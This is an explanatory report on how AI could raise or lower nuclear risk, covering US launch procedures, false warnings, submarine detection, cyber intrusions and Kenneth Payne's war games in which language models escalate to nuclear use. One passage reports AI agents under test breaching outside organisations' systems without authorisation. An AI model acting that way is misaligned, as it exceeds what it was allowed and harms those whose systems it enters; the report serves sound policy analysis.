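# Governing the effects of AI on nuclear risk: what international, national and local bodies can do

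## Nuclear command, artificial intelligence and the three levels of government

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that detect a nuclear attack, inform a national leader and carry the leader's orders to nuclear forces. The nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) each need some version of it. Artificial intelligence can affect the risk of nuclear war from inside these systems, where it might sort warning data or draft options for a commander, and from outside them, through conventional war, cyber operations and false information. International bodies, national governments, AI companies, and state and city governments could each help manage this risk, though their powers are very unequal.

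Few agreed limits on nuclear arsenals remain. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

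### One alert, from sensor to launch crew

The US Department of Defense divides NC3 into five functions. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list them as situation monitoring (warning), planning (making war plans), decision-making, force direction (sending orders) and force management (keeping the forces trained and ready). More is public about the American system than about any other, so the example here is an American alert. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out the response to a Russian missile attack minute by minute. Blair had been a missile launch officer, but the account is one expert's reconstruction of secret procedures, and the times are approximate.

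Planning and force management come before any alarm. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed instructions, military planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers review the results. This produces a short menu of strike options in a "black book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Staff at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear forces, keep revising the plans behind the menu, for example by removing Russian missile silos from the target list if Russia dismantles them. Force management involves assigning and training crews and maintaining missiles, submarines and bombers. All of it has to meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement.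 Crews must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order.

If Russia launches missiles, US infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute and send the data to warning teams at STRATCOM, at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command. By minute 4, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear attack on North America is under way. Between minutes 4 and 9, if confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach. Ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. This second detection is important because the warning system depends on comparing two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.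 The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this dual phenomenology. A fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor is unlikely to affect the other in the same way.

The decision begins before that comparison is complete. In Blair's timeline, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options at minutes 9 to 10, and the president then has until about minute 17 to deliberate. He can pick an option from the black book, ask STRATCOM to build a new one, or wait to see whether warheads land. In the time available, STRATCOM can build a new option for a small number of weapons but not for hundreds. The president may ask advisers for their views, but they have no vote.

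If the president orders a strike, the Pentagon's command centre checks his identity against a code on a card and converts the order into an encrypted message. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is reportedly about 150 characters long, enough for the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Between minutes 20 and 22, the crews compare the message with codes from their own safes and prepare the missiles. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, just before the first Russian warheads arrive. Submarines start firing at about minute 35, and nobody can recall or disarm any of these missiles in flight.

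Five crews of two officers share a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews turning their keys are enough to launch, so six of the ten officers could refuse without stopping the launch. This design protects the "always" half of the requirement. On the "never" half, Blair mentions in a footnote that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

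Experts disagree about how long the president would have to decide. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, and Knight-Boyle cites estimates of less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, because the military needs part of the incoming missiles' roughly thirty-minute flight to rule out a false alarm and part to launch its own missiles. These estimates may differ less than they seem to, because in Blair's timeline the president deliberates while the radars are still confirming the attack. A president who insisted on waiting for the radars until minute 15 would have about two minutes left, in line with Lewis's estimate. Congress commissioned a study of ways to give the president more time, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

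### Who may order a launch

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he needs nobody's agreement. The National Security Council first wrote this rule down in 1948. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that the rule is partly meant to stop a rogue commander from launching on his own. The president's authority covers first use as well as retaliation. Officers must refuse an illegal order, and Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that people would question an unexpected order before acting on it. It is hard to know how far that would restrain a determined president.

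Less is publicly known about other states, though in most of them it is fairly clear who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In Russia and France the decision belongs to the president, and in the United Kingdom to the prime minister. In China it belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and which Xi Jinping chairs. India and Pakistan each assign it to a command authority under the prime minister; Pakistan's includes the heads of the armed services. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives command to Kim Jong Un alone and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

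### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether deliberate, accidental or caused by one side misreading the other. For example, the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry messages for both the nuclear and the conventional forces of the United States. An enemy might destroy one to hamper a conventional campaign, and the United States might mistake the loss for the start of a nuclear attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence officials have warned that an attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would be highly escalatory.

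Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. According to Knight-Boyle, US land-based missiles weaken it because they sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target. A president who believes that an attack is on its way must either launch them or risk losing them. Missiles on a submarine that the enemy cannot find create much less pressure to launch.

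### Kinds of AI, and which of them are in use

"AI in nuclear command" may refer to any of four rather different technologies, and the differences affect what a rule would cover.

The oldest kind is rule-based automation, software that follows instructions its programmers wrote in advance, of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". It entered air defence in the 1950s, when the American SAGE system connected command centres through one of the first computer networks. The most drastic example is the Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, whose designers wanted a retaliatory order to go out even if a first strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a duty crew still had to take the last step.

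Machine-learning software extracts patterns from a large number of examples instead of following written rules. An engineer could train such a system on past infrared images to tell a missile plume from a fire. It may then outperform hand-written rules, but its makers cannot fully list the rules it has learned. It can also fail on inputs unlike its training examples, which cannot include a real nuclear missile attack because nobody has recordings of one.

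Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are machine-learning systems that have learned from enormous quantities of text to produce text. A headquarters could use one to summarise intelligence or draft courses of action. An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, connected to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. An agent could search a military network for an intruder and then close the gap that let the intruder in.

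Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts who had written about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" in the US Department of Defense, except for work such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has stated broader intentions. General Anthony Cotton, while he commanded it, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep a human in the loop. (A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action.) His statement doesn't specify which kind of AI he meant.

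Analysts largely agree on where AI would go next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), written as groundwork for exercises on AI in NC3, covers the subsystems for warning, decision support and the rapid revision of targets. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", above all in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. He was making a recommendation, but people sometimes repeat such remarks as if they described systems already in service.

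Evidence about other countries is poorer still. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, wrote in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI into their nuclear command systems. The association had been more cautious two months earlier in its fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), which describes militaries adding AI to all their operations, "including potentially" nuclear command. Neither passage names a Chinese or Russian system. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, said on the same podcast as McGuire that how each country is integrating AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". On the public evidence, rule-based automation is long established in NC3,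 machine learning is probably entering its peripheral functions, and the use of language models or agents inside it remains unconfirmed for any country.

### Who holds which powers

The intergovernmental level consists of bodies formed by states, such as the United Nations and the review conferences of the NPT (the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons). These bodies own no nuclear weapons and command no nuclear forces. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and General Assembly resolutions on weapons are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but any of the P5 can veto them. The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-armed states that the NPT recognises. Cortino and Murphy found no legal framework, as of May 2026, requiring nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. International bodies usually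 reach companies only through the laws of their member states. The European Union is unusual in regulating companies directly, but its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

National governments hold nearly all of the direct power. They own the weapons, command the crews and decide which software goes into NC3, and they can bind companies through legislation, contracts and export controls. Under the US Constitution, the executive branch runs the forces and negotiates treaties, the Senate votes on whether to consent to ratification, and Congress as a whole controls the money and can demand information. Congress already requires, for instance, a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack. Its control of the money gives it considerable leverage, since the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and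 modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion over ten years.

Subnational bodies are states, provinces, regions, counties and cities. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties or, unless Congress consents, to keep troops or warships in peacetime. No governor or mayor has a part in the launch process. Subnational bodies instead have legal power over companies and residents. Unless national law overrides theirs (pre-emption), they can regulate business, attach conditions to what they buy, and grant or refuse building permits.

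State and local governments run emergency services, and mistakes in those services could add to nuclear risk. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's Emergency Management Agency mistakenly sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing it. The military had detected no missile, and the state's alert system was not part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). But Knight-Boyle asks what people would have assumed if the same mistake had happened during a crisis with a nuclear-armed adversary.

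AI developers belong to none of these levels and have no public authority, but they need separate attention because private companies build many of the most capable models and armed forces buy from them. The Department of Defense has also looked to commercial systems for future improvements to NC3. A developer decides what a model will refuse to do, tests it before any customer can, and often learns first how it fails. It may also sell the same model to people with no connection to nuclear forces, who can use it for cyberattacks or forged video. But a developer's power is less secure than a government's because it rests on contracts and product design. A defence ministry that dislikes the terms can go to a competitor or ask the legislature to change the law.

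## How AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear use

AI can contribute to nuclear use only through a sequence of events that ends with a weapon being released by a person or by an automatic system built to do so. Some sequences begin inside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), with a warning, a recommendation or a launch procedure. Others begin with conventional war, a cyberattack, a forged video or fear of a rival's AI. Most could stop at several points before a launch, and AI could help stop them at some of those points.

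### False warnings

For a false warning to lead to nuclear use, software would first have to label a harmless event, such as a fire or a satellite launch, as a missile. The duty officers would have to report medium or high confidence in an attack, and data from the other sensors would have to support the warning or arrive too late. The president would then have to believe the report and launch without waiting to see whether warheads land.

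Better software could make the initial mistake rarer. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor. Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that decision depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

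How much such improvements help depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose, for illustration, that one event in a million is a real attack, and that a classifier detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Out of a billion events, 1,000 are attacks. The classifier flags 990 of them, along with about a million harmless events, so only about 0.1% of its alarms are real.

| Warning arrangement (per billion events) | Attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
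|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| One classifier with a tenth of the false alarms | 990 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors of the original quality that both raise the alarm | 980 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| Two sensors that make exactly the same errors | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |

Requiring a second independent sensor to confirm each alarm raises the share of alarms that are real far more than a tenfold improvement in the first sensor does, though it means missing ten more attacks in every thousand. But if one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that fools both sensors, the share of joint alarms that are real falls from about 50% to about 8%.

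If armed forces use one AI model to merge satellite and radar data into a single warning assessment, officers can no longer compare two independent sources, because an error in the model affects everything they see. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. The technology could well help analysts, but they would still need to see each sensor's data separately.

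AI that sorts warning data would sit between the sensors and the officers, where two American false alarms began. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD showed a large Soviet attack because data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no launches, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays at US command posts show incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles displayed kept changing and differed between command posts, and again the sensors had detected nothing. Officers caught both errors because they could consult the sensors without relying on the faulty equipment.

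On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American intercontinental missiles to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty at a command centre outside Moscow (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*). A satellite had misread sunlight on clouds as missiles, according to NYU DRI's *From Reading Men to Predictive Machines*. Petrov, who had no radar confirmation, decided that the alarm was false and did not pass it on as an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, cites his decision as evidence of the value of human judgement and argues that AI cannot yet exercise doubt in this way. However, a different officer might have believed the alarm.

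Dumbacher concludes in Foreign Affairs that people must keep control of early warning until engineers can prevent hallucinations (confident false outputs) and spoofing (deception by false inputs). McGuire wants AI throughout early warning, but the two positions are closer than they may seem. Software could screen the data while officers keep access to the raw readings and the authority to reject the software's conclusion.

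### Time to decide

A missile's flight time is fixed, so if software checked data faster, the president could have more time to think. In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate. If AI made a reliable assessment available three minutes earlier, he would have about ten. Faster planning tools might also let US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) build larger new options in time, so that he would depend less on the black book.

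Whether faster processing gives leaders more time depends on how governments use it. The STRATCOM commander told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the statement in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warned that the faster pace could weaken human oversight of nuclear decisions and the plans behind them. More data can also take up the time that faster processing saves. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation.

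A rival may see the same improvement as a threat. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences suggest that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less (*Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The 90-second figure is a hypothesis, and no American source confirms it. But if Chinese commanders believed it, they would expect much less warning of an American strike. They might then keep more missiles ready to fire as soon as sensors report an attack, which would make any false alarm in China more dangerous.

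States differ in how quickly they can launch, and the slower ones have more time to discover a mistake. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States can launch within minutes on warning of an attack. France has no such policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

### Trusted advice and delegated launch

Decision-support software can describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action. SIPRI warns that even a description can push a leader towards escalation through its wording or layout. It also distinguishes puzzles, such as where a missile will land, from mysteries, such as whether a rival is moving its bombers to attack or to protect them. Software may calculate very well where the missile will land, because the answer follows from physics, but the data may not reveal the rival's intentions.

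Bad advice from an AI system would lead to nuclear use only if it favoured a strike, the leader accepted it, and nobody in a position to object did so in time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes acceptance more likely. Experiments have measured both this bias and the escalatory choices of language models in war games. Kimball fears that commanders will receive lists of options from an algorithm and overlook solutions that a person might have invented. A well-designed tool could also widen the choice, for instance by adding non-nuclear options or showing how weak the evidence is. SIPRI suggests requiring several people to authorise a decision, which would guard against both technical faults and one leader's bias.

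US forces used AI to identify possible targets in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi links the dangers of relying on unverified intelligence to a strike on 28 February that hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

Delegated launch goes further, because the machine would act without a leader's approval. Its purpose is to deter an enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing the leadership, since retaliation would follow anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. But removing the need for approval, which makes the threat credible, also makes errors dangerous. If the system wrongly registered the leadership as dead, perhaps because an earthquake or a cyberattack had cut communications, it would start a nuclear war unless a person could still stop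 it.

Britain relies on people rather than automation to protect its ability to retaliate. Its submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open only if they judge that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Weapons can also operate autonomously after the launch order. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly navigate by itself once deployed. A person would still decide to send it, but might be unable to correct it afterwards.

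### Faster conventional war

AI lets armed forces find targets and plan strikes faster. This could be dangerous in a war between nuclear-armed states because their conventional and nuclear forces share communications satellites and other systems. US early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and some US stealth bombers can attack ships as well as carry nuclear weapons. Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads.

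AI could help one side destroy dozens of radars, launchers and command posts in a few hours. Even if the attacker wanted only control of the air, the defender would have lost part of its nuclear warning system and could not tell whether a nuclear strike would follow. The war would turn nuclear if the defender concluded that it was about to lose its remaining nuclear weapons and that firing them was better than waiting. A slower campaign would give diplomats more time to explain its limits. Planners could also reduce the danger by using the same AI software to mark equipment with a nuclear role, so that commanders avoid it.

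Recent wars suggest that attacks on such equipment do not lead directly to nuclear use. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its revised 2024 doctrine lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could justify their use. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to fear a disarming Ukrainian nuclear strike afterwards. India's 2025 war with Pakistan also stayed conventional, although Kimball of the Arms Control Association writes that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. He does not name the site.

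### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said an attacker could remove this capability by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems needed to order retaliation, or shooting down the missiles that survived. If AI made any of these feasible, both sides would have a reason to fire first.

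Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mainly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise drowns out. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the same podcast that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide under water. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that detects wakes. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and a defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

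In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection. The gain was gradual, and Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) points out that navies can use better sensors and underwater drones to protect their own submarines as well as to hunt a rival's.

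These judgements apply to some navies more than others, because it matters whose submarines are hiding, who is looking for them, and where (Cote 2019). From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet force at once.

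Missiles on trucks are more exposed, and machine learning is better suited to finding them. Armed forces have more satellite images than analysts can study, and they can train software on pictures of launchers from military parades. If the software narrows the search area enough, an attacker can cover it with nuclear warheads without knowing each truck's exact position. Defenders can respond cheaply with netting over roads, decoy trucks, faster vehicles, and short moves at night or under cloud. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* finds that simple operating measures can keep mobile missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American space radar could follow China's missiles continuously, but thought that the United States had so many warheads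 that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed.

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its nuclear weapons. If the rival has 50 mobile launchers and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one survives. A single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile defence could in principle intercept a few of the surviving missiles, and AI might help it tell warheads from decoys, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a large salvo to overwhelm it.

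The main counterargument concerns future inventions. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* contends that AI-assisted research could change the prospects of a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. Studies of known sensors cannot rule this out. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that nuclear weapons are simple devices by today's standards and that submarines hide them under a vast ocean, so even a rival with much better AI might not escape retaliation. Much depends on how fast AI advances, because decoys and quieter submarines help only if the defender has time to introduce them. Lalwani accepts that a sudden leap in AI could change the calculation.

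For now, the evidence suggests that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, at least for states with large and varied arsenals. SIPRI considers smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, more vulnerable. A state may also act on the fear that its weapons could be found, even if they can't be. The Chinese studies raise the concern that American AI could find and destroy enough of China's roughly 620 warheads to prevent retaliation. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the review of these studies does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles. The concern may still make China less willing to limit its arsenal, and SIPRI considers it a probable reason for the Chinese build-up.

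Better image analysis could also help arms control. Software that recognises launchers could count them for a treaty's monitors. Monitors need only a total, which they can compile over months, while an attacker needs to locate each launcher within minutes. A treaty could therefore, in principle, allow enough observation to check a limit on launchers without making the missiles easy to destroy.

### Intrusions into command networks

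Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the hardest to assess. An intruder might blind early-warning systems or delay launch orders, and even a short delay could help an attacker who was hunting launchers at the same time. But nuclear-armed states use several networks with different software, an intruder who stays inside for long risks discovery, and the attacker can't test the malware on the real target. Disabling the network might not prevent retaliation either. Britain's submarine commanders carry letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government is destroyed, and Russia's Perimeter system is designed to transmit launch orders if its leadership is killed.

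Defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and the Pentagon is already bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Stronger defence lowers nuclear risk by keeping warnings and orders reliable and by giving a leader less reason to fear that he must act before his network fails. However, it is still unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

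An intrusion could also come from an AI agent that nobody had ordered to attack. In 2026 agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Agence France-Presse's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If an agent entered a military network this way, the victim would not know whether the intrusion was deliberate. Investigators might trace it to computers in a rival country, perhaps at a company that also supplies its armed forces. The rival government would deny responsibility whether or not it had ordered the intrusion.

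According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai adds that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity by itself, and that the other country might mistake this response for an attack and retaliate. Leaders could have only minutes to judge what had happened, which is one reason Jiang proposes a hotline for AI incidents.

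Such an accident would end in nuclear use only if the agent reached NC3, or something NC3 depends on, and the victim mistook the intrusion for the start of a nuclear strike. In peacetime, the victim would be much more likely to investigate and make an angry diplomatic protest. During a crisis, when each side already expects an attack, the mistake would be easier to make.

### Forged evidence

AI makes it cheaper to produce a convincing video of a president announcing a strike or a false satellite image of missiles leaving their shelters. An adversary could also feed false data to a warning system. In 2026, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of the risks of false data amplified by AI, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times that Beijing gives these risks great weight.

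A forged video would probably not persuade a president by itself, since intelligence agencies and sensors could contradict it. But if it convinced the public, an ally or a local commander, the president could face demands for action, and troops might move before anyone exposed the forgery. The rival would see real troop movements and might respond to them. Nuclear use would still require leaders on at least one side to conclude that an attack was under way or unavoidable. AI could help analysts compare a suspicious image with other evidence, but this would be of little use if the correction came after forces had moved.

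### Fear of a rival's AI

A government might also attack because of AI that its rival has not yet built. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* discusses an argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could create openings for a disarming preventive strike. They propose deterring such projects by threatening to disable them, but other specialists dispute this.

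AI could lead to nuclear war if a government feared that a rival's AI would soon make the government's nuclear weapons useless, and believed that waiting was more dangerous than attacking now. It might begin by bombing the rival's data centres with conventional weapons. The rival would then have to accept the damage or retaliate, and the exchange could escalate. To attack, though, the first government would have to be very confident about how the rival's AI would progress, which is hard to predict from outside. It would also have to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, because the rival's arsenal would still work.

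Perry World House also cites an opposing view from Edward Geist, who thinks AI may help deception more than detection. If AI helps states hide their weapons and mislead their rivals, a disarming strike remains risky and deterrence holds. Lalwani doubts that an American president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Such doubts would restrain a president considering a first strike, but officials in Beijing could not be sure the president had them.

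## What experiments show about AI advice and escalation

Researchers have studied AI and escalation in two main ways. Some have language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis and record how far the models escalate. Others give people advice from software and count how often they accept it when it is wrong. The war games attract more attention, but the experiments on people are closer to how armed forces use AI now. There is no public evidence that any state plans to let a language model launch nuclear weapons.

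### Kenneth Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known war game, which he reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 but a much larger army.

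On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number up to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The player who chose the more escalatory action gained "territory", a score for strategic advantage, and a lead of five points won the game. To imitate accidents, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher.

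### What the 95% measures

Press reports of the study often quote a figure of 95%, which Payne uses for two different results. The first is the share of games (20 of 21) in which both players at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The second is the share in which at least one player reached level 450, a limited nuclear strike, or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. But two of the higher levels, 850 and 950, are threats in which a player targets cities or prepares a strategic strike without firing. A game could therefore count towards the second figure without a nuclear explosion, and Payne does not report how many games had one.

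| Level reached | Share of games (either player) | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal or higher (125+) | 100% (both players: 95%) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike or higher, including strategic threats (450+) | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat or higher (850+) | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear attack (1,000) | three cases, two of them accidents | 0% | 7% | 14% |

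*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies the 95% figure to signalling in its headline but to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) restates it as at least one detonation in 20 of 21 matches. *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* (Live Science) gives about 75% for tactical weapons and about half for strategic threats. Those numbers are close to the averages of the three models' individual rates (76% and 43%), which do not measure the share of games in which each occurred.

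Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports indicated that the enemy was about to strike. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule escalated both to all-out attacks. One deliberate attack in 42 chances (two players in each of 21 games) is very weak evidence of how often such attacks would occur. Even if the 42 chances were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%.

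Counting by game also makes nuclear strikes look more common than counting by decision does, because a game counts if either player crosses the line even once in up to 40 turns. Payne lists 28 actions at level 450 or above that came before a game's last turn. Even if both players had also crossed the line on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 660 choices, or 11%.

The absence of concessions is perhaps more worrying. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. After a nuclear action of any kind, including a signal, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes that figure as the response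 to nuclear use, although it also covers signals. For actions at level 450 or above, Payne reports 18% in one passage and 14% in another.

### How far the rules and prompts drive the result

Payne's game rewards escalation. The more aggressive player gains territory, which decides who wins, and in several scenarios the leader reads that backing down will bring disaster. In the first-strike scenario, both players also read that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that simply followed its prompt would attack, so obedience to the prompt may explain part of the result.

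Payne replies that the same prompts produced very different games. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond a nuclear signal. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show how often any of these models would use nuclear weapons under neutral rules.

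GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It reached level 450 in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline, where it often faced certain defeat if it did nothing. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, including those about a coming first strike and the overthrow of the government, and Payne concedes that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from that of the scenario.

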